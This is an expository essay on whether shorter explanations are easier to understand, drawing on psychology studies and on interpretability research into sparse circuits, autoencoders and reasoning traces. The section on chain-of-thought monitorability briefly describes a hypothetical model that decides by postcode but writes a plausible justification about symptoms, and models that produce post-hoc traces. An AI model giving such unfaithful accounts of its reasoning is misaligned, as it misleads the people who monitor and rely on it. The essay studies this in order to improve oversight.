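*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about length. It presents a method for explaining why a program chose one meeting timetable over another. The program assigns penalty points to each inconvenience and looks for a low total. Suppose the chosen timetable has 2 points and the alternative has 5, 3 for a clash with one colleague's wishes and 2 for a clash with another's. The explanation can leave out the second clash and still show why the alternative is worse, because the first clash alone has more points than the whole chosen timetable.

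To find out whether people like shorter explanations, the researchers described two meetings between four people and asked participants to compare two explanations of the timetable. In one group, 64.1 per cent found an explanation that mentioned two people's preferences easier to understand than one that mentioned three people's. In the other, 81.0 per cent found an explanation that mentioned two people's preferences easier than one that mentioned all four. Most participants in both groups would also rather give the shorter explanation to someone else.

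The researchers had predicted that people would both prefer and better understand the shorter explanations, but they tested only preference. None of the 127 people in the analysis had to show their understanding, for example by predicting how the timetable would change if one of the four became free in the morning. Those who found the shorter explanation easier may well have been right, since it gave them less to take in. But 23 of the 64 people in the first group said the longer explanation was easier.

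### When people want more causes

People sometimes prefer everyday explanations that give more causes. In a study published in 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues had people rate explanations from sources such as an online forum where users explain things as if to a five-year-old. People preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. The researchers proposed that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. For example, someone told that a bakery closed because the rent went up might wonder how the café next door survived. Learning that the owner also fell ill and a supermarket opened across the road makes the closure seem almost unavoidable.

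The Psychonomic Society's commentary on this study, *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, suggests a different reason. People may have learned that events of this kind usually have several causes. They would then prefer the longer account of the bakery because it is more likely to be complete, much as they prefer one disease when they think two would be an unlikely coincidence.

Zemla and colleagues returned to the question in 2023. According to a summary by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, preferences varied, but people liked explanations with more causes better when they included mechanism, meaning how a cause produces its effect. "A winding malfunction" names a cause of the clock's skipped hours, while "The spring slips when someone winds it, so the hands jump forward" also describes how the fault could make the clock skip. Such details make an explanation longer without adding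 a cause, so the same person could prefer both fewer causes and more words.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared three arrangements with 544 adults. They preferred the simpler explanation most strongly when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was weaker when there was only one effect to explain, and in the third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation.

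### Longer rules about cities and mushrooms

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested how the length of a rule affects how plausible people find it, using rules of the kind that machine-learning programs produce. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of living in cities, films and mushrooms. People compared a short rule with a longer one, about equally accurate in most pairs, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In one pair, both rules identified edible mushrooms, but the short rule mentioned only the odour, while the longer one required a broad gill, a smooth stalk, one ring and brown spores.

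In the paper's five experiments, 390 people made 2,958 judgements, 1,002 of them in the main experiment on length. The table shows how closely the length of a rule correlated with its plausibility in that experiment. A correlation of 1 would mean that people always ranked longer rules as more plausible, and 0 would mean no connection.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
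| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20* |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37* |

Only the results with an asterisk were statistically significant. People did not clearly favour short rules on any subject, and they tended to favour longer ones on two. The mushroom result is the strongest but comes from only ten pairs of rules, so it may depend on the particular conditions in them. The analysis also treated every judgement as independent, although many participants gave several.

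Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics that people could understand without being able to tell whether a rule was right, so participants had to go by what sounded convincing. Doctors know more about medical rules than these participants knew about theirs, but doctors have also objected to short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations that listed every attribute and how strongly it counted for or against the diagnosis.

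One reason may be that a short rule can identify something without describing it. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out an elephant at the zoo. But someone who had never seen one would learn nothing from the rule about its size, grey skin, tusks or big ears. A longer rule that lists these features describes the animal more fully, even though nobody needs them to recognise it.

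### Is it a mistake to prefer the longer rule?

Extra details can also appeal to people when they shouldn't. In a famous experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In their study, 85 per cent of people chose the second answer. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

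P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. Similarly, a rule with several conditions may sound more like a description of a poisonous mushroom than a rule with one does.

An extra condition can make a rule more likely to be true, whereas an extra detail makes a statement about Linda less likely to be true. If every mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous, then every mushroom with a foul odour and a white veil is poisonous too. So a person who finds the longer rule more believable isn't necessarily wrong, at least when it contains all the conditions of the shorter one.

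People might also misread the word "and". "She invited friends and colleagues" usually means she invited both groups, not only colleagues who were also friends. Someone who read a rule that way would think each extra condition made it cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated two parts of the experiment with people who had first passed a test of what "and" means in a rule. For cities, the preference for longer rules disappeared, with the correlation falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained significant.

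Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference in one case but not the other. This is uncertain, because the harder test excluded 31 per cent of people in the city task and 44 per cent in the mushroom task, compared with 11 and 13 per cent before. Those who remained may have been more careful readers in general.

Small samples can also make longer rules look better. In another experiment, people saw rules about films and how often each had been right. A short rule that English-language films get bad ratings was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent. A longer rule, limited to English-language films from 2010, was right for 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. People tended to prefer rules with higher percentages, but the number of films a rule covered made no clear difference. Longer rules usually cover fewer cases, so someone who looks only at percentages may choose a longer rule whose success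 is partly luck.

### Feeling that one understands

These preferences don't show what people could do with the explanation afterwards. Studies that measured both preference and understanding have sometimes found that people did not best understand the explanation they preferred. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, for example, lay users preferred charts but understood text better.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because the attempt had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was weaker for facts, film plots, and procedures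 such as baking biscuits.

One of their suggestions is that people who can see a device's parts mistake what they see for what they know. The same could happen with an explanation of an AI system. A nurse with the health line's rules on her desk may feel that she understands them until the sheet is out of sight and a colleague asks her what the program does with a cough at noon.

A long explanation can also make people surer that an answer is right without helping them judge whether it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The 179 participants in the second experiment saw answers of three lengths. The shortest had about nine words and stated only the answer and how sure the model was, as in "I am somewhat sure that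 the answer is [A]". The medium-length answers added a brief reason and typically had 24 to 34 words. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. To see whether this confidence helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often they gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would score 50 per cent. People averaged 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, and the analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

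The words about certainty were more useful than the reasons. The models had calculated a probability for each answer, but people didn't see it. When the researchers selected only the cases where the wording matched this probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low one, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' ordinary explanations.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the reasoning. When participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer, they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. An expert might have used the longer explanations to find mistakes. The experiment measured how well people judged the answers, so some may have understood the explanations and still accepted a wrong answer.

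### Reading too much into an easy explanation

An explanation that people find easy, and mostly understand, can still mislead them about what it leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a program that predicts the risk of a disease:

- a bar chart of how important each factor is to the program overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes with two of the factors
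- a sentence about what would have changed one person's prediction, for example that the program would have rated their risk as low if they had a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30
- the full model, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation with a table of weights

People judged two statements about each explanation. The explanation showed whether the first was true or false, but it did not contain enough information to settle the second, so the right answer there was "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, the bar chart might show that insulin matters a great deal to the program, but it can't show whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk, because the bars show only how much each factor matters.

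People judged the first kind of statement correctly 85 per cent of the time with the map and 68 per cent with the bar chart, but only 53 per cent with the sentence and 50 per cent with the full model. They also rated the map and the bar chart higher for being easy to understand and having enough detail. Their ratings therefore matched how well they understood what the explanations contained.

The ratings did not reliably indicate how well people recognised what was missing. The sentence did best on the second kind of statement, but even there only 39 per cent of people saw that they couldn't tell, compared with about 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three answers. People who drew unsupported conclusions were also more confident, on average, than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

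Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are the most prone to misreading, but the evidence is mixed. The map and the bar chart led to more misreading than the sentence, but in the main analysis they were not significantly worse than the full model, which people found hard. Each type of explanation also needed its own statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others. The study compared forms rather than lengths, so it can't show that a shorter chart would mislead more people than a longer one.

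Still, these experiments give reasons to distrust people's confidence in both long and short explanations. A long explanation can persuade people that an answer is right when they can't check it. A short or tidy one can leave out something important without their noticing, as when people relied too much on the score with whole-number weights in the experiment by Skirzynski and colleagues. Asking which version people prefer won't reveal either problem, because people who are wrongly confident have no reason to complain.

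The health line could look for both problems by including some questions that nurses can't answer from its explanation. If it tells them that fever is the most important factor in the program's decisions, it could then ask whether the program would put through a caller with a fever and no other symptoms. A nurse who answers "yes" may like the explanation and remember it word for word, but she has taken it to mean that a fever is enough.

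## Does size measure intelligibility in research on language models?

The health line can check an explanation against its program's rules because the rules fit on a page. Nobody can do that with a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by multiplying and adding millions or billions of numbers. These numbers, called weights, come from training on examples. Researchers can print every weight and still not know how the model performs any task.

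Researchers trying to understand language models have looked for something smaller to read than the whole model. Some search inside the network for the few parts that produce a particular behaviour. Others study the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Both groups often use size to judge how easy what they find is to understand, though they don't always count shorter as better.

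### Counting the connections in a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithms a network has learned. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a particular task without the rest. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make circuits smaller by forcing most of the weights to be zero while training small language models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A weight of zero connects nothing, so each part of the network has only a few connections to trace.

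Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that kept the model's error below a fixed level. It switched off the other parts by freezing each one at its average activity. The team then counted the circuit's edges, which are connections with a nonzero weight. Their main measure of interpretability is the average number of edges across the 20 tasks.

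The sparse models did far better on this measure, with circuits about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

A circuit's size matters for two reasons. A smaller circuit gives a researcher fewer parts to inspect, since a counterpart 16 times as large as a nine-edge circuit would have 144 edges to trace. A small circuit also shows where in the network a behaviour takes place, if it passes two checks. The model must still do the task when only the circuit is working, and it must do badly when only the circuit is switched off. The circuits in the sparse models passed both. Without such checks, a small count would mean little, because anyone can draw a small diagram that doesn't match how the model works.

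The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. Later in the network is an attention head, a component that copies information from one place in the text to another. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. Most programmers could probably follow this description on a first reading.

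### A smaller circuit that takes longer to explain

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers in Python should end with one square bracket or two. The list needs two if it is nested, meaning it contains another list. In the simplified diagram, this circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, fewer of each than the circuit for quotation marks, but it is harder to explain.

The circuit has a signal that marks opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all the text so far, and the model uses the average to measure how deeply nested the list is. A second head produces the double bracket only if the average exceeds a threshold. The diagram shows how these parts are connected, but a reader also has to work out how the average behaves. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and two among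 100 give 0.02. The circuit can therefore treat a long nested list as a flat one.

Gao and colleagues drew this conclusion and tested it. When they made nested lists long enough, the model closed them with a single bracket. They could also get it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in a comment above the list. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs, as in a forward simulation test, which is good evidence that they understood it.

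The comparison between the two circuits is rough. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand, and their description leaves out 59 other components. They write that they are confident about the mechanism for quotation marks and "reasonably confident" about the one for brackets. Still, the example shows that how hard an edge is to explain can depend on what passes along it. A signal whose strength matters needs more explanation than one that is either on or off, and they list signals whose strength matters among the limitations of their method.

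They also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To see whether people could understand the circuits, they studied three by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. They had chosen these three for looking simple, and the people who interpreted them had also built the method. A programmer from outside the team might need much longer, or might follow the diagram easily and miss the problem with long lists.

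This reduction in size also differs from the shortening in earlier sections, because the courier firm wrote two versions of the same rules, whereas Gao and colleagues compared the circuits of two different models. Making a model sparser without making it larger also makes it less capable, and the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. The team has begun to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal signals into those of an existing dense model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the dense model produced. The team considers these results preliminary and expects circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works.

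### Can each connection be described briefly?

A circuit with few connections is still hard to understand if nobody can say what each one is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights could be explained in one of the sparse models from the previous study and three other models. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then used those places to write short descriptions of when the weight mattered, each consisting of a small program and a one-line summary.

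The researchers scored a description by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only in the places the description picked out. A description passed if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and if restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovered at most 25 per cent. It also couldn't cover more than half of the text, because otherwise "this weight always matters" would pass.

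The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that had a good description. The last column includes only weights whose description reliably remained good across ten new samples of text.

| Model | On the text used to write the description | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
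| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models therefore had fewer connections, and more of those connections had a short description that worked, which supports the use of sparsity. The table also shows that a short description can easily seem right when it is wrong. In Pythia-70m, 12 per cent of the weights appeared to have a short description that worked, but almost none of these descriptions passed the stricter test.

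Even in the best model, about 85 per cent of the sampled weights had no reliable short description. The successful descriptions identify when a weight matters but don't explain what it contributes. Some are just lists of words or numbers, such as "200, 201, 202", and a person might not see what the items have in common. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the descriptions by running the models, so the percentages don't show how many would help a human reader.

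### Counting bits instead of features

Researchers can also describe a network's activity with new units, called features, instead of its neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and expresses the activity at each point as a combination of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as French text. People can't rate every feature during training, so researchers usually aim for as few active features as possible, assuming that this makes the result easier to interpret.

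Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed minimising description length instead. They imagine sending a friend the network's activity in coded form, together with the dictionary needed to decode it. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the message has to say which features are active and how strongly. This takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ D) bits

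where k is the number of active features, B is the number of bits needed for the strength of each one, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. The term log₂ D is the cost of picking one feature out of the dictionary, so a larger dictionary makes every choice more expensive.

They compare three ways of describing the activity of GPT-2, an early language model, with seven bits for each strength:

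| Description | Active features | Features in the dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own activity | 768 | No dictionary needed | 5,376 |
| An ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary autoencoder gives the shortest description with either figure, but it has an advantage because it reproduces the activity only approximately.

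Anyone who counted active features would choose the last description, because only one feature is ever active. But its dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text, so a reader learns nothing from one entry that applies to the next text. The health line would have the same problem if it gave every possible caller a separate code. Measuring description length rules out such a dictionary because it would take so many bits to write.

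Counting bits also helps to decide when to merge two features into one. Suppose that half of all texts are in French, half are about medicine, and the two are independent. The features "French" and "medical" can describe every text, with an average of one active per text. A system that minimises active features would instead use three: "French and medical", "French but not medical" and "medical but not French". At most one of these is active for any text, and the average falls to 0.75. But if each feature is encoded separately, the three take about 2.43 bits per text, while the original two take only 2. If the French texts were exactly the medical ones, a single joint feature would take 1 bit instead of 2, and merging the two would make sense.

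Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on images of handwritten digits. The features that gave the shortest description looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. When fewer features were active, they looked like whole digits the system had memorised, and when more were active, they looked like small fragments. Strokes do seem the most natural way to describe a digit, but the researchers judged this by looking at the pictures.

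Two parts of the method show where bits stop being a good guide to a reader's effort. The first is the treatment of the dictionary. A full description has to include the dictionary, but the formula omits it because it is needed only once and its length becomes negligible when spread over enough text. That is reasonable for a computer that processes millions of tokens. But for a person who wants to understand a few predictions, as for the new nurse checking a single rule, learning the vocabulary may be most of the work.

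The other is a requirement that people be able to understand each feature separately, which the researchers added because short descriptions aren't enough. The explanation of several features is then just the explanations of each one put together. Otherwise a reader would have to learn how the features affect one another, and 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs. The researchers base this requirement on the limits of human working memory, which description length doesn't measure.

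### A guarantee that depends on the reader

Gauderis and colleagues apply description length to explanations of whole networks. Their criterion is whether a description becomes shorter by enough to justify being harder to interpret. For example, replacing simple components with fewer, more complicated ones might not meet it.

They also prove that a shorter description will always pass the test if the code used to measure length gives shorter descriptions to the structures that people find easier to interpret. A researcher could try to meet this condition by choosing a code that favours sparse or hierarchical structures, but the proof can't show that people find these structures easier. If they don't, the description can get shorter while the explanation gets harder to understand, and only a test with readers would reveal it.

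Gauderis and colleagues concede in their suggestions for future work that standard complexity "assumes unbounded computational capacity, poorly modelling humans". Kolmogorov complexity, for example, ignores the time needed to expand a short description. They point to a newer measure called epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Such a measure might rank explanations more like people do, although people are limited by forgetting and losing their place as well as by slow calculation.

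Another approach, called compact proofs in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations*, measures how much computation an explanation saves. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The proof could always run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation lets the proof skip most of those inputs and still come close to the true accuracy. The explanation's simplicity is measured by how much computation it takes to check the proof. This is closer to measuring effort than counting symbols is, but it measures a computer's effort rather than a person's, and nobody yet knows how to make the method work for much larger networks.

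The same paper distinguishes three other measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. The first counts a very complex object and a very simple one equally, as one thing each. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right definition of simplicity for neural networks an open question.

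### The best explanation for whom?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) agree with Wilkenfeld that understanding is closely related to compression, but point out that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. Which compressions help depends on the person interpreting them, so there may be no single definition that is right for everyone.

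They argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations people start with, the types of explanation they find easy, and what they want to do. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model's behaviour may need much less detail than someone who has to guarantee how well it performs.

For example, an engineer who only wants to stop the model from writing double brackets could use the four-edge diagram of the bracket circuit to find which part to switch off. An engineer who has to promise that the model will handle long lists correctly also needs to know about the average. The shorter explanation is better for the first engineer because the rest would be a distraction, but it could lead the second to make a false promise.

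Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness by how closely the steps of an explanation match the network's own intermediate steps on a given set of inputs, and they don't think it is relative in the same way. Two people may need different amounts of detail, but a wrong description of the network is still wrong if one of them finds it clear. People do have to choose how to measure the match and how precise it must be, which again depends on their purpose.

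Their argument is philosophical, and they recommend more research on what makes explanations accessible to people, including those with different backgrounds. Other work on network internals also hasn't tested explanations on outside readers. Gao and colleagues interpreted their own circuits, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey inspected their own features, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim relied on automatic scores, and Gauderis and colleagues developed a theory. Smaller circuits may well be easier for other people to understand, but it would take such a test to show it.

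### When a longer trace is more useful

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often at great length. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is in ordinary language, so reading it seems much easier than tracing connections. Researchers have often judged traces by their efficiency and assumed that a trace without repetition or reversals would be easier to follow.

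Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared the efficiency of reasoning traces with how useful they were to a weaker model. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models answering questions from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and law school entrance tests. They gave a much weaker model the first 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of each trace, let it finish the problem each time, and used its average accuracy as the score. A trace that led to the right answer only at 80 and 100 per cent would score two out of five.

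The table shows six of the 12 models. A brevity rank of 1 means the shortest traces, and a usefulness rank of 1 means the traces helped the weaker models most.

| Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy | Brevity rank | Usefulness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 (tied) | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
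| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |

The two scores mostly disagree. Longer traces tended to be more useful, with a correlation of 0.68, and the three models with the longest traces ranked top three for usefulness. The abstract's claim that the most efficient models rank lowest is too strong, because the model with the shortest traces came seventh. Its traces averaged 686 tokens, about an eighth as many as OpenReasoning-32B's.

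A likely reason is that a short trace, like the short explanation the father received at 2 a.m., leaves out steps that a weaker model needs but the strong model doesn't. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for the usefulness of its traces. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful traces (correlation −0.39).

A trace could score well on this measure by giving away the answer in its first line, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84. It also stayed fairly similar when they adjusted for length, so length alone did not explain why some traces were useful.

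These are all correlations across models that also differ in training and style, so they don't show that making one model write more would make its traces more useful. A model could easily add 3,000 tokens of repetition without making its traces any more useful.

In another experiment, weak models had to judge whether the answer in a trace was right. In mathematics, when they flagged an answer as wrong, they were more often correct if the trace came from a model that had scored well for usefulness. For the science questions, this connection disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The researchers suggest that a weak model can check a line of algebra from what is on the page, but can't check a chemistry fact it doesn't know. Adding steps may therefore help mainly readers who know enough to check each one.

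All the readers in this study were language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters in the main tests. Roytburg and colleagues list the lack of human readers as a limitation. This matters because people, unlike small models, may get bored by 5,000 tokens of text or skip to the end.

### A readable trace can still be wrong about the model

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage, but don't score brevity. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. A trace in a language the user can't read could get full marks for coverage and none for legibility, while a single clear sentence that skips the calculation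 could get the reverse. A long trace that explores several wrong paths can get full marks for both.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade traces on the user's behalf. They checked that it lowered the legibility score when they rewrote a trace in a fictional language, and the coverage score when they deleted steps. On difficult problems, it then gave five models between 97 and 100 per cent for legibility and between 95 and 99 per cent for coverage.

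One of the five was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 99.7 per cent for legibility and 96.7 per cent for coverage but came 11th out of 12 for usefulness to weaker models. The studies used partly different problems, and the marks are so close together that they hardly separate one model from another. The results may also differ because the readers did. A capable marker may fill in a missing step without noticing, as experts often do, whereas a small model has to rely on what is written. We can't tell from either result how an ordinary user would do.

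Emmons and colleagues also distinguish legibility and coverage from faithfulness. Suppose the health line used a language model that decided which callers to put through mainly by their postcodes, but wrote a clear paragraph about fever and breathing to explain each decision. The paragraph could get full marks for legibility and coverage, because a nurse could follow it and reach the same decision. But it would be wrong about why the model made that decision, and the nurse would be surprised by how the model handled the next caller from another postcode.

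Researchers can't yet measure directly whether a trace matches the model's internal reasoning. Emmons and colleagues reduce the problem by using only tasks so difficult that a model probably has to write out its steps to succeed. On an easier task, it may reach the answer without the text and produce a justification afterwards. A person can usually read a trace, but reading it doesn't show that the model relied on the steps in it. Circuits tend to have the opposite weakness. Researchers can test whether the model relies on a circuit by switching parts of it off, but they may need a day to interpret it.

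### What people said about long traces

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31. The users read a trace with errors in it and had to understand the reasoning, find the wrong steps and work out what had caused them.

Several users described the traces as too long, repetitive and poorly organised. The users wanted more concise traces that highlighted the assumptions and turning points. Chen and colleagues conclude that long traces cause cognitive overload. These findings support the usual case for brevity, but weaker models did better with traces from the models that wrote most.

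The users had other complaints besides length. Four of the nine said they couldn't trace the conclusions back to their premises because the model had corrected itself, branched off or returned to an earlier step. One of them also said some steps made abrupt jumps, which suggests that parts of the trace needed more words. The users also read in different ways. One first checked whether the overall plan was reasonable, another looked for the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. A summary written for one of them might leave out what another was looking for.

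The survey recorded the difficulties people reported but didn't compare their performance on long and short traces. With nine participants, it can't show how common each problem is. People's impressions can also mislead in the other direction, since in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations made people more confident without helping them judge the answers.

Many commercial products shorten traces by showing users a summary or hiding some of the steps. Chen and colleagues object that this removes context people need to check the reasoning. Their tool, ReasonDiag, keeps the full text available and adds two diagrams. One gives an overview of the trace and shows how errors spread from step to step, and the other shows which statements each conclusion depends on. The tool also marks possible errors, with evidence the user can inspect.

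According to Chen and colleagues, interviews with 16 people indicated that ReasonDiag helped them understand traces, find mistakes and identify the causes. Its users have more material available than people who read the plain text. If the tool does make traces easier to understand, the nine users who found traces too long may have been reacting partly to the work of figuring out how the steps fitted together.
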